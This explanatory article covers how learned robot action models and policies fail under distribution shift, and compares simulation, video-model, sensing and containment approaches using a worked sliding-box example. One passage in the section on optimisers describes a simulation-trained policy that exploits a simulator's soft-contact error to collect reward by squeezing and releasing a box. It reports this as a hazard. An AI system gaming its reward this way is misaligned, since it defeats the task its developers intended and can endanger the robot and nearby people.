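# How robot action models fail outside their training conditions

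## How robots predict the results of their actions, and what it means to leave training conditions

A robot action model is a learned model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. A robot can use one to choose between possible movements, and engineers can use one to test a robot's behaviour without running the hardware. Control theorists were already using predictive models to guide decisions in the 1960s and 1970s, but these were mostly equations or simulators written by hand. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and presents a software platform for testing the newer, learned models. Developers train these neural networks on recordings of robots at work, and often on ordinary video too.

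Those recordings were made in particular rooms, with particular cameras, objects and robots. A working robot will eventually encounter a different floor, a heavier load or a camera that someone has bumped out of position. Researchers call this difference between training conditions and conditions in use a distribution shift. The model still makes equally precise predictions under a distribution shift, but they may be wrong.

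### The sliding box

Suppose a robot shoves a box so that it slides across a table and stops at a mark. The state is everything about the robot, the box and the table that matters for the task, such as the box's position, the hand's speed and the table's friction. An observation is the data from the robot's sensors, typically camera images and joint angles. It leaves out much of the state, including the friction, which doesn't appear in a camera image. An action is a command to the robot. For the arm in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a project that trained a large video model and then used it for robot control, an action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the gripper. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.

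A forward model does a different job. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state:

next state = f(state, action)

For the box, school physics supplies f. The box leaves the hand with speed v and energy ½mv², where m is its mass. Friction pulls back with a force μmg, where g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how strongly the two surfaces grip. The box stops after the distance d at which friction has used up the energy, so ½mv² = μmgd. The mass cancels:

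d = v² / (2μg)

At 0.5 m/s the box slides about 3.2 cm when μ is 0.4 and 6.4 cm when μ is 0.2.

Suppose a developer trains a forward model only on the first table. The model can fit every recorded shove with the rule d = v²/7.85, which has no variable for friction. On the slippery table, the same rule predicts half the true distance. If the mark is 3.2 cm away, the robot shoves the box at 0.5 m/s and it stops 3.2 cm past the mark. The right speed would have been about 0.35 m/s. The slide lasts a quarter of a second, and once the box has left the hand, the robot can't correct its motion without going after it. This is a hidden physical change, meaning a change in mass, friction, delay or something similar that the camera image does not reveal.

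Researchers have studied tasks similar to this one. In *Poke and Strike* (2025), Aoyama, Moura and colleagues studied a robot arm that strikes pucks towards a goal beyond its reach, so it gets no second try after a bad strike. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) uses a simulated version in which the policy is not given the friction or the puck's radius. In *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025), a brick has to slide down a slope and stop on a grey band. Its friction coefficient ranges from 0.24 to 0.40 in both training and testing, so the robot faces an unknown friction but not one outside its training range.

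### Three designs for choosing an action

Robot designs differ in whether they predict the results of actions and, if so, where they use the prediction. In the notation used here, h is the history of observations, ℓ is the instruction (such as "push the box to the mark"), A is the next several actions, and O is the observations that will follow. The probability of the actions A given h and ℓ is p(A | h, ℓ).

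A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that developers build on a model of images and text. It outputs actions without having to predict their results:

p(A | h, ℓ)

Here A is usually an action chunk, a series of actions that the policy predicts at once. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), for instance, uses a VLA for a two-armed surgical robot in which each action in the chunk holds target positions for the arms and instruments. Lu, Zhai and colleagues' survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) describes most VLAs as reactive, meaning that they map observations to actions without explicitly modeling how a different action would have changed the scene. A VLA trained on the first table does not predict how far the box will slide, but the box still overshoots because the VLA repeats the 0.5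 m/s shove from its demonstrations.

A world action model, or WAM, starts from a video-prediction model instead and predicts both the future scene and the action:

p(O, A | h, ℓ)

The design has moved quickly into released products. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), from a company that makes image generators, is a WAM with 7 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Some WAMs generate O and A together. Others generate the future first and then work out which actions would bring it about:

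p(O, A | h, ℓ) = p(O | h, ℓ) × p(A | O, h, ℓ)

The last factor is an inverse model, the reverse of a forward model. It takes the scenes before and after an action and returns an action that connects them. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that several actions may fit the same two scenes, so an inverse model has to allow for several answers or apply a rule for picking one. Among the systems that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Cosmos-Policy and DreamZero generate the future and actions jointly, while LingBot-VA conditions its actions on a predicted future.

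It is easy to misread the factor p(O | h, ℓ) as a forecast of what some particular action will do. No action appears in it. It describes how a scene like this one tends to continue under this instruction, and if the training videos mostly end in success, the generated box will tend to stop at the mark on any table. Friction then matters only when the inverse model picks the shove. Probability theory permits the opposite order as well, and *OpenWAM* (2026), a framework for assembling WAMs from parts, supports both:

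p(O, A | h, ℓ) = p(A | h, ℓ) × p(O | A, h, ℓ)

This time the first factor is what a VLA outputs, and the second is a forward model, which predicts the consequences of proposed actions.

A forward model of that kind, one that takes a starting observation and a given series of actions and generates what should follow, is an action-conditioned world model. It does not control anything by itself, as Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) stress in their tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models*. Something has to propose actions and pick one. In a planner, a search procedure does this. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, give the robot a picture of the finished task and search for

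the A that minimises ‖F(h, A) − z‖

where z is a list of numerical features that a network computes from the goal picture, F(h, A) is the forward model's prediction of those features after the last action in A, and the bars add up the differences. The planner needs no demonstration of the particular task. It does need the forward model to be right about actions that nobody has yet tried in that spot.

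### One planning cycle

Planners of this type usually use model predictive control (MPC), in which they plan several steps ahead with the model, execute the first few, observe the result, and plan again. The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* works this way. A network turns a camera picture of the current scene into features, as it has already done with a picture of the goal. The planner then draws 800 candidate actions at random from a bell curve. For each candidate, the forward model predicts the features that would follow, and the planner scores the candidate by how far those features are from the goal picture's. It fits a new bell curve to the best candidates and draws again, for ten rounds. The centre of the final curve becomes the chosen action. The arm carries it out, the camera takes a new picture, and the search repeats. Choosing one action takes 16 seconds on a single graphics card.

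In that experiment, the planner looked only one action ahead. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), which tests planning from three-dimensional measurements of a scene, searches over sequences of five actions. Its planner scores 300 sequences in each round and keeps the best 30. After 30 rounds, it has run 9,000 rollouts inside the model. (A rollout is one run of a series of actions, whether on a real robot, in a simulator or inside a learned model.) Each planned action lasts five time steps, and the agent executes all 25 steps before it observes anything new.

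For those 25 steps the agent acts open loop, meaning it carries out planned actions without using new observations. A closed-loop robot chooses each next action, or short group of actions, from a new observation. Most systems fall between the two. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a VLA with 552 billion parameters, predicts actions in chunks of 16 for a standard set of simulated tasks and uses eight actions from each chunk. Its execution horizon, the number of actions from a chunk that the robot carries out before it uses a new observation, is therefore eight.

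The horizon matters because of compounding error, in which small mistakes grow as each one leads to states further from the training data. To predict two steps ahead, a forward model uses its first prediction, including any errors, as the input for the second. Zholus and colleagues train their models partly on the models' own outputs to slow this growth. On a real robot, a new observation replaces the predicted state with a measured one, at least for the parts of the state that the sensors can detect.

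### Four kinds of shift

The training data of a forward model consist of triples: an observation o, an action a, and the observation o′ that came next. Their probability splits into three factors,

p(o, a, o′) = p(o) × p(a | o) × p(o′ | o, a)

which stand for what the robot tends to observe, what it tends to do there, and what then happens. Conditions can change in any of them.

A change of appearance affects only how the scene looks. If somebody paints the box red or switches on a lamp, the box still slides as far as before, and an ideal model would predict the same distance. But a real network computes its prediction from pixels, so unfamiliar pixels can cause errors.

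Geometry includes the positions of the camera and the box, and the arm's starting pose. *V-JEPA 2* shows how much it can matter. Its model receives no measurement of the camera's position, so it has to infer from the image which way a command such as "ten centimetres to the left" will move the hand. Often the robot's base is outside the picture, and the image then doesn't contain enough information to determine the direction. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked across their experiments.

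A change in physics alters p(o′ | o, a) itself, so the same shove in a scene that looks the same leaves the box in a different place. The platform that Maes and colleagues built lets researchers alter mass, density, gravity and friction as well as colours and shapes, but their illustration of the altered scenes omits the physical changes because a single frame cannot show them. A model that receives only one image therefore cannot detect such a change. It needs evidence of how the box moves or outside information about the physics.

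A model can also fail when an action is outside the range it was trained on, even if the table, camera and box are unchanged. Suppose that every training shove on the first table had a speed between 0.3 and 0.6 m/s, and that the model has fitted a straight line through the sliding distances at those two speeds. Within that range, the line is off by at most 3 mm. At 1.5 m/s, it predicts a slide of about 15 cm, but the box slides 29 cm. *V-JEPA 2* capped each action at a hand movement of about 13 cm because larger movements were rare in the training data.

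Planners are especially vulnerable to this last problem because they search for the action with the best predicted result. They therefore favour actions whose results the model predicts to be better than they are, and such errors are most likely where data are sparse. Maes and colleagues suspect that this is why TD-MPC2, a planning method, solved only 12% of trials on a block-pushing task when it had only a fixed set of recordings to learn from. The best method in the comparison solved 94%.

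These kinds of shift seldom occur one at a time outside the laboratory. A tablecloth changes both the colour and the friction of the table, so an engineer who sees the robot miss will not immediately know which change caused the miss.

### Why a low average error proves little

Developers usually check a model by reporting its average error on held-out data, which are recordings set aside before training. This error estimates how well the model will do on new samples from the same conditions. Held-out shoves from the first table have the same lamp, camera, friction and range of speeds as the training shoves, so the error on them doesn't show how the model will do when those conditions change. The rule d = v²/7.85 has zero error on these held-out shoves but is off by half on the slippery table, and the straight line is accurate to within 3 mm on them but misses by 14 cm at high speed.

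Adding a few unusual recordings to the test set is of limited help, because averaging hides the large errors on them. If a model predicts 99 shoves with an error of 1 mm each and one shove on a slippery table with an error of 3.2 cm, its average error is 1.3 mm. A close fit also doesn't show that the model has found the rule behind the data. Maes and colleagues point to studies of learned physical systems in which large models matched the recorded motions accurately but failed to recover the laws that produced them.

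Their own experiments also tested whether prediction error measured under the new conditions reveals which attempts will fail. They ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings on Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The settings ranged from the training data itself to random movements with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction error rose as the conditions moved further from training, but within a setting, successful and failed plans had largely the same spread of errors for both models they examined.

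Zholus and colleagues report a result that seems to show the opposite. They trained models from 22 million to 8 billion parameters and measured each one's error on scenes absent from its training data. Models with lower error also planned better, and the relationship was strong enough that the researchers recommend using the error as a stand-in for tests on a real robot. Both findings can be true, because this one is about ranking different models, while the earlier one is about sorting the individual runs of a single model. Lower error on new scenes is a fair reason to prefer one model to another, but a poor basis for trusting that model on any particular run.

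Even the ranking of the models depended on how they were trained. Among models trained to predict only two steps ahead, training compute was weakly linked to success at reaching around an obstacle, and a 300-million-parameter model did better than one with a billion. A clear trend appeared only after the researchers trained the models to predict ten steps ahead. The researchers also measured prediction error only over nine-step sequences of recorded actions, on kinds of robot already in the training data. This measure covers new kitchens and tabletops well, but it doesn't isolate a change in friction or include actions that a planner might come up with on its own.

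## Four views on how to keep robots reliable when conditions change

A robot trained on one table will eventually have to work on another, and roboticists disagree about how to prepare it. Some would train it in advance on thousands of simulated tables. Others would build it on a model that has been trained on a great deal of video and has learned something about how objects slide. A third group wants the robot to observe the scene more often as it works and to learn from its own attempts on real hardware. A fourth assumes the robot will fail at some point, for example by pushing a box off the table, and works on detecting failures in time and limiting the damage.

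Hardly anyone rejects three of these outright. The argument is mostly over which one deserves the bulk of the money and effort.

### Vary the simulation until reality is one more variation

Domain randomisation trains a robot in many simulated worlds whose physics and appearance vary at random. Such variation is easy to produce because an engineer can change a simulated table's friction by typing a number. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, an early paper on the technique, applied it to locating objects in camera images. According to its abstract, a model may treat reality as "just another variation" if the simulated worlds differ enough from one another. In the sliding-box example, a robot that has practised pushing boxes at every friction from 0.1 to 0.6 has already practised on surfaces similar to both tables.

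In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argues that robots will develop the way language models did. Language models were first trained by imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce human examples, and Vedder attributes two of their early faults to it. They gave confident guesses when they lacked the answer, because a confident guess usually matches more of the right answer than "I don't know" does. They were also poor at telling what causes what, because a model that only observes doesn't have to learn this. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, mostly removed these faults by scoring whole attempts on their outcome, so a model scored badly if it made a false statement and couldn't recover.

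Robot policies still learn mostly by imitation. When one fails, developers often use DAgger, a method in which they let the policy run, have a person supply the right actions for the situations it got into, and retrain it. Vedder thinks people can't keep doing this for every new task. The alternative in the essay is "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", which means rebuilding a real task in a conventional physics simulator, letting the policy practise there by trial and error, and then returning it to the robot.

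Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" in this route, but concedes that researchers still have to figure out how to make reinforcement learning work for robots. The field is "science rich and data poor", with no equivalent of the internet to train on. The comparison with language models is also imperfect, because a simulated table only approximates a real one, while a maths problem is the same in training and in use.

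World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial version. Engineers record a real robot, its surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, and rebuild all of it as an interactive simulation. They run the same actions open loop on the real robot and in the simulation, and compare how the objects move. Then they vary the simulation's clutter, physics and camera position, among other things. The company reports that policies trained this way handled cables, test tubes, markers and pencils on real robots for an hour at a time without human help. It says the policies used no real-world training data, although the engineers used real demonstrations to build the simulations.

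World Labs argues that neither hardware trials nor video adequately covers the physical properties and failure conditions that a robot needs to train on. After a failure on hardware, somebody has to reset the objects and maintain the machine, and even internet-scale video doesn't cover these conditions systematically. A simulator can also supply information that is hard to get on hardware, such as exact contact forces and what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

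World Labs concedes that an object's weight and friction may be uncertain, and that cables and packaging deform in ways that simple models miss. It considers a simulator useful if it ranks policies correctly and shows where they fail, even if simulated success rates differ from real ones. To check this, the company tested each version of a policy for passing a cube between two arms in 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, and the rankings agreed. Half of the trials used cube positions outside the training region. That is a change in geometry, so the agreement is little evidence that the rankings would hold for a cube that is heavier or more slippery than the simulation assumed.

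Walking is the usual example of successful training in simulation. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and moved the result to hardware without adjustments, but says the strategy works less well for many other tasks. The sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and on hardware, evidently varies by task.

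### Learn from video how scenes evolve

Advocates of video models object that VLAs are built on models that learned to describe pictures, and a model can describe a mug without being able to predict what happens to it when a gripper closes. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues that a WAM is better placed to handle new tasks because a video model has had to predict how things fall, fold and slide. This gives the WAM a physics prior, meaning expectations about motion that it has before it gets any data from the new task. "Physics is more general than semantics," NVIDIA writes, because the way things fall or slide doesn't change from one object to another.

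That is true of the law of friction but not of its coefficient. The rule for stopping distance, d = v²/(2μg), holds on every table, but a robot can't learn μ for this table from any amount of video of other tables. With the prior, it can predict that a shoved box will slow down and stop, but it needs some evidence about the surface to predict where.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) makes the technical argument for WAMs, using one called DreamZero. A VLA can move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it has learned to recognize her from web data and to move things from robot data. But it can't untie a shoelace if nobody has demonstrated that. DreamZero starts from a video model with 14 billion parameters, so the robot data mainly has to teach it which motor commands go with which visible movements. Varied recordings teach this better than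 many repeats of one task. In the researchers' tests, DreamZero made more than twice the average progress of the best VLA.

Most of DreamZero's remaining failures began with an error in the predicted video, which the arm then followed. Ye and colleagues find this encouraging because a better video model should make a better robot. It also means that nothing in the policy caught the error before the arm moved. They also acknowledge weaknesses in speed, memory and precision. DreamZero needs two data-centre chips to make seven predictions a second, while some VLAs exceed 20 on consumer hardware. Its visual memory covers about six seconds, and it is unreliable at tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

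NVIDIA's post *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* is more cautious. It calls the main claims for WAMs "hypotheses, not conclusions" and says that clean matched comparisons don't yet support them. These include the claims that actions are easier to infer once the desired future is known and that video teaches a model how words relate to physical change. The post also describes an informal trial in which Google's video generator Veo 3.1 received one picture of a robot beside a toaster and an instruction to push the lever and then pick up an orange. The generated motion was smooth and in the right order, but the lever never went fully down, the arm sometimes seemed to pull it up, and the two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand.

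Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who founded AMI Labs, agrees that robots must predict but objects to predicting video. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, says that a world model should not be a video generator, a simulator or a digital twin (a detailed replica of one real system). Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of a talk in Davos, explains why with the example of a camera that turns halfway around a room and stops. No model can work out what the people on the other side look like, so a model that predicts video has to blur them or invent them. LeCun prefers a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts abstract features instead and can leave out whatever is unpredictable. The robot then searches for actions whose predicted features match those of the goal, as the arm in *V-JEPA 2* did.

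LeCun went further in a talk reported in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, saying that generative models do not work in the real world at all. DreamZero seems to contradict this, since it generates video and controls real robots. It is also faster than *V-JEPA 2*, which took 16 seconds to choose an action. LeCun admits a large gap in his own programme. According to Stellar Moments, he calls hierarchical planning, in which a robot splits a long task into stages and the stages into movements, "completely unsolved".

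Neither camp learns about robot actions mainly from ordinary video. *V-JEPA 2* trained on about a million hours of video, but according to its abstract, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the part that predicts the results of actions trained on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In arguing for WAMs, NVIDIA concedes that each new type of robot still needs its own round of training.

### Look often and learn on hardware

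Rodney Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should rely on sensing it "appropriately and often enough". Brooks's robot Allen treated each sonar echo as a force pushing it away, stronger for nearer obstacles, and moved in the direction of the combined force. A separate reflex halted it when something was directly in front. Allen could cross a room this way without predicting anything. Brooks also added a layer that steered towards distant places. Because obstacle avoidance kept diverting the robot, this layer had to measure how far it had actually moved and send corrections.

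When conditions change, a robot that checks the results of its actions can soon correct a wrong prediction. If a box stops short, the robot detects this and pushes again, without needing the value of the friction coefficient μ.

However, this approach depends on sensing the world "often enough". Most of Brooks's robots updated their controls every 0.04 seconds. The box slides on the slippery table for about six such updates, and the hand loses contact before the first. Brooks had a similar problem with Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that moved so fast for the range of their sensors that reacting to the latest reading was not enough, and they needed a special braking scheme.

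In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks also emphasizes sensing and criticizes companies that train humanoid robots from video of people's hands. Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. The human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch alone, according to Fortune's (2025) report on the essay. Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot to record demonstrations, captures little more. Brooks endorses a colleague's list of what it lacks: force at the wrist, fine finger control, touch, and precision better than one to three centimetres. The colleague concedes that none of this matters much for folding towels.

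Brooks concedes that learning from large datasets "undeniably worked much better" than older methods for speech, images and language, and that this surprised him. But he argues that engineers had first chosen a suitable input in each case. Speech systems, for example, learned from sound that engineers had processed using decades of telephone research into what a listener needs to hear. A robot that learns dexterity from camera images alone has no similarly suitable input for force.

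Others on this side of the debate emphasize practice on real robots more than new sensors. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview published by the investor Sequoia Capital, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence give priority to deploying robots in real settings. They use reinforcement learning from the robots' own experience to get past the limits of imitation.

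Every substitute for experience from real attempts has its own biases, which the policy learns. A policy trained on teleoperated demonstrations learns to work like an operator who can't feel the object, and a policy trained in simulation learns what works in the simulator. Only real attempts include real friction, but they are slow and they break things. In the Davos talk, LeCun pointed out that a car learning to drive from scratch by reinforcement learning would have to go off a cliff thousands of times before it learned not to.

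### Expect some failures and contain them

However broad a robot's training, the robot will eventually face situations that the training did not cover. Data unlike the training data is usually called out-of-distribution. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022), Sinha, Sharma, the Stanford roboticist Marco Pavone and colleagues argue that roboticists should therefore ask how competent the whole robot is in such situations, not only how each learned part performs in isolation. In their view, a wrong prediction is tolerable if another part of the system detects it, or if the worst it can cause is a wasted attempt.

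WAMs add some urgency to this view. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports a warning from a survey of about a hundred papers: a model that confidently predicts the wrong future can set off a long chain of actions that is hard to stop.

The containment can be very simple. Edwards (2025), in *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*, quotes Brooks's advice to stay at least three metres from any full-size walking robot. That rule works no matter what the robot's software predicts. Allen's halt reflex was similarly independent, since it kept running unchanged beneath the layers Brooks added later.

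LeCun would put the limits inside the planner, as "guardrail objectives". In simplified form, the planner looks for

the A that minimises T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are the states that the world model predicts, T measures how far the last one is from completing the task, and G is a penalty for unsafe states. Suppose the table ends 5 cm beyond the point where the box leaves the hand. The model from the first table predicts a slide of 3.2 cm, so G adds no penalty. On the slippery table the box slides 6.4 cm and falls off. A guardrail that depends on the model's predictions fails along with them.

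An engineer could instead cap the speed of the shove from outside. If friction never drops below 0.2, the box stays on the table as long as

v ≤ √(2 × 0.2 × 9.81 × 0.05) ≈ 0.44 m/s

and this holds whatever the model predicts. But the cap has a price. At 0.44 m/s, the box on the first table slides only 2.5 cm, and the mark is at 3.2 cm, so the robot can no longer do its job in the conditions it was trained for. The cap also gives no protection on a surface with a friction of 0.1, where the box would slide almost 10 cm.

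Monitors involve a similar trade-off between stopping the robot so often that it becomes useless and stopping it so rarely that they miss real problems. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a two-legged robot falls over if it cuts its power mid-stride. Containment can limit a failure, but it doesn't improve the robot's ability to do the task.

### Combining them

A team can use several of these approaches at once. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, describes how real experience can correct a simulator. The robot records what happened on hardware, and a program searches for the simulator settings that would best have reproduced it:

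the e that minimises Σ (x′ − f(x, u, e))²

Here x is the measured state, u the action, x′ the state that followed, f the simulator and e its adjustable settings. In the box example, e is the friction coefficient. If a box shoved at 0.5 m/s stops after 6.4 cm, the coefficient is about 0.2, and the robot can then practise thousands of shoves at that value in simulation. The method works only if the simulator has the right settings to adjust. If the table is also tilted and f has no variable for slope, the search will return a friction value that makes up for the tilt when the robot shoves in one direction but gives wrong predictions when it shoves in the other.

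Simulation can also play a smaller part. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) describes a "vibe simulator", a simple model that isn't expected to get the physics right but is good enough for finding faults in the whole training process before the robot starts learning on the real system.

DreamZero combines video prediction with frequent camera updates. It plans in chunks of 1.6 seconds, and after each chunk, real camera images replace the predicted ones in its memory. This stops an error in one predicted video from feeding into the next. Ye and colleagues say that it eliminates compounding error, but it can't correct errors within a chunk, and the box's whole slide fits within a sixth of a chunk.

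LeCun doesn't want a world model to be a simulator, but he still has a use for simulators. Stellar Moments reports that a simulator can supply the data that adapt a general video model to a particular robot, provided that it simulates how the robot moves rather than particular tasks. In his lecture, LeCun also includes reinforcement learning as a way to adjust the model when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. Prediction can also help with containment. NVIDIA describes Sereact's Cortex 2.0 as a system that generates several possible futures, scores them for progress, risk and efficiency, and acts on the best.

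Money and computing power limit how far teams can go with this. A WAM's training sequences are often about ten times as long as a VLA's, and NVIDIA expects most teams to commit to one or the other first, although it thinks a hybrid will probably win eventually. People within each camp also disagree. Vedder favors traditional simulators, whereas World Labs builds its simulations partly with generative models.

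### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over which changes the training covers. Domain randomisation prepares a robot for the changes an engineer chose to simulate. If the simulator varies friction but not slope, it never produces a tilted table. World Labs thinks that starting from a measured real task keeps such omissions small. Advocates of real experience doubt that anyone can list the relevant changes in advance.

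The predictions may also be wrong. DreamZero's arm follows its predicted video closely, so agreement between the two shows only that the robot did what it planned, not that the model would have predicted a different result for a different shove. LeCun expects video generators to fill in plausible detail where they lack information, so the model may well predict that the object slides to the mark even when the shove wouldn't send it there.

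Even accurate predictions might not make a robot more robust than one controlled by a VLA trained on the same data. NVIDIA cites two policies that differed only in their starting model. One succeeded in 36.8% of trials on a simulated test, and the other in 28.1%. NVIDIA credits the architecture, but by its own description, the better starting model differed from the other in being trained on actions from several domains. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of predicting video from the effect of richer data.

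The disagreement is different for hidden physical changes. All sides agree that a single image can't reveal them, but they disagree about where the missing information should come from. Training in simulation can expose a policy to many levels of friction, but the policy still has to infer the current level. A video model can use evidence from recent frames if the object has moved in them. Brooks would say that the robot should be able to feel the friction.

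Feedback can help more to make up for a bad model when the robot updates often and its mistakes can be undone. A robot that updates every 0.04 seconds can correct a push while its hand is still on the box, but one that carries out 1.6 seconds of movement between updates often can't. If the box stops short, the robot can push it again, but if the box falls to the floor, the next observation comes too late to prevent the fall.

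The last dispute is whether to rely on detecting prediction errors or on setting fixed limits in advance. In the Davos talk, LeCun said that a JEPA model's prediction error rose sharply when it was shown impossible events, such as a ball stopping in mid-air. That might make a useful alarm, but a box that slides twice as far as expected breaks no law of physics, and by the time the error appears, the box may have gone over the edge. A fixed limit acts sooner, but it depends on an assumption, such as a friction coefficient of at least 0.2, and someone has to justify that number for a kitchen they have never seen.

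## Whether training in varied simulations prepares a robot for the real world

The case for simulation depends on how much of a policy's success there survives the move to hardware. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, separate two things that roboticists often run together. One is the mismatch between the simulator and the world, in how objects move and in what the sensors record. The other is the change in performance that follows from it:

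gap(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Here π is a policy and J is its expected return, the average reward it collects per attempt. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, J is the success rate. According to the survey, no simulator can match the world exactly, and none needs to, because a policy can be robust to the remaining differences. A policy that always fails in both simulation and the real world has a gap of zero, so a small gap is a good sign only when the success rates are high.

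### Where the gap comes from

Contact is the best-known source of mismatch between simulation and reality. Real surfaces deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and two touching objects can suddenly stick, slip or separate. To run fast, simulators approximate this behavior with a few contact points, a simplified friction law or a stiff spring with a damper. They also simplify objects' shapes when checking for collisions, and check only at discrete time steps. Even a good contact model needs accurate parameters, and friction is hard to measure and changes as surfaces wear.

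Motors also behave differently in simulation than in reality. In most simulators, a motor produces the commanded torque, or turning force, immediately. Real motors lag, their gears have some play, and the manufacturer's software often filters commands in ways that customers can't inspect. A battery's voltage also drops under load, which reduces the torque available when the robot needs to accelerate hardest.

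Delays in the software and wiring add to the lag. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 2 cm in 40 milliseconds, so a policy that learned when to stop the hand in a simulation without delays will stop a real one 2 cm past the intended point.

Sensor errors are usually more regular in simulation than in the real world. Many simulators add random errors of a fixed size to each measurement, whereas real errors depend on distance, temperature, motion and the surface in view. Real depth cameras, for instance, fail to measure parts of shiny or transparent objects. Rendered images often leave out lens distortion and the unusual effects of real light. Most robot simulators also treat every body as rigid, so they model cloth and cables badly and ignore the slight bending of the robot's own arm.

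*Physical AI* adds two causes of failure that have nothing to do with physics or cameras. Training may leave out objects and starting positions that the robot later meets, or the simulation may count the wrong thing as success. For example, it might count a plug as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if a real socket wouldn't hold it. Engineers have to work out which problem they have before changing anything, because more accurate friction values won't fix a bad definition of success.

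### How an optimiser exploits simulator errors

These errors would matter less if they were spread evenly over all policies. Training makes them worse by searching for the policy with the highest simulated return, which is

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. The search can raise the total by finding a better policy or by finding one that the simulator flatters. A planner that searches a learned forward model has the same weakness.

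A policy trained in simulation can learn to exploit errors in the simulator's physics. Suppose a simulator models the contact between a fingertip and a 100-gram box as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m and too little damping. If two fingers squeeze the box with a force of 20 N, each sinks 2 mm into it, and each spring stores ½ × 10,000 × 0.002² = 0.02 joules. If one finger suddenly lets go, the spring under the other launches the box at about 0.63 m/s, and it slides 5 cm on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.4. A real box might be a hundred times stiffer, and the same squeeze would then store a hundredth of the energy and move the box only half a millimetre. If the reward in simulation depends only on where the box ends up, the policy can learn to squeeze and release the box as readily as it learns to push it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies that exploit the simulator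 in this way can be dangerous on hardware, both to the robot and to people near it.

### Training on a range of simulators

Domain randomisation makes such tricks less profitable. Let ξ stand for a full list of simulator settings, including masses, friction and delays, and let ρ be the distribution from which the training program draws them. Training then looks for

the π that maximises E_ξ∼ρ [ J(π, ξ) ]

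which is the policy with the highest return averaged over simulators drawn from ρ. The squeeze works only where contacts are soft. If ρ includes plenty of stiff ones, a policy that relies on it will score badly.

An engineer has to choose ρ and can easily choose badly. In the box example, suppose the mark is 3.2 cm away and a shove succeeds if the box stops within 1.1 cm of it. The policy gets one shove and has no information about the friction. If training covers coefficients from 0.35 to 0.45, a shove at 0.5 m/s always succeeds in simulation, but the box slides 6.4 cm on the slippery table because the range was too narrow to include that table's coefficient of 0.2. With a range from 0.2 to 0.4, a shove at 0.41 m/s succeeds across the whole range, since the box slides between 2.1 and 4.3 cm.

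If the range is widened to run from 0.1 to 0.6, no single speed works everywhere. The best speed, about 0.5 m/s, succeeds on 61% of the range but overshoots on the slippery table, which the policy could handle when the range was narrower.

Wide ranges can also produce cautious policies. If the table ends after 5 cm and the reward penalizes a fall far more than a miss, the best policy for the wide range slows down to 0.31 m/s, which keeps the box on the table at every friction in the range. On the original table, the box then stops after 1.2 cm, well short of the mark.

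### An early test with a puck

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) describes the now-classic test of randomised physics, in which an arm with seven joints had to push a puck to a random spot on a table. The researchers varied 95 settings between simulated attempts. The puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5, its mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kg, and the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times its default value. They also varied the time between actions and added noise to the measurements. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on a cluster with 100 cores.

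They compared four policies:

| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised training, with a memory of the whole attempt | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised training, with the last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised training, with only the current state as input | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No randomisation, with only the current state as input | 51% | 0% | 10 |

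Randomisation raised the policy from total failure to moderate success, and memory probably accounts for most of the remaining improvement. A policy that remembers how the puck has responded so far can adjust its pushes, rather than using one compromise push for every surface. When the researchers taped a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, the success rate was still 91%.

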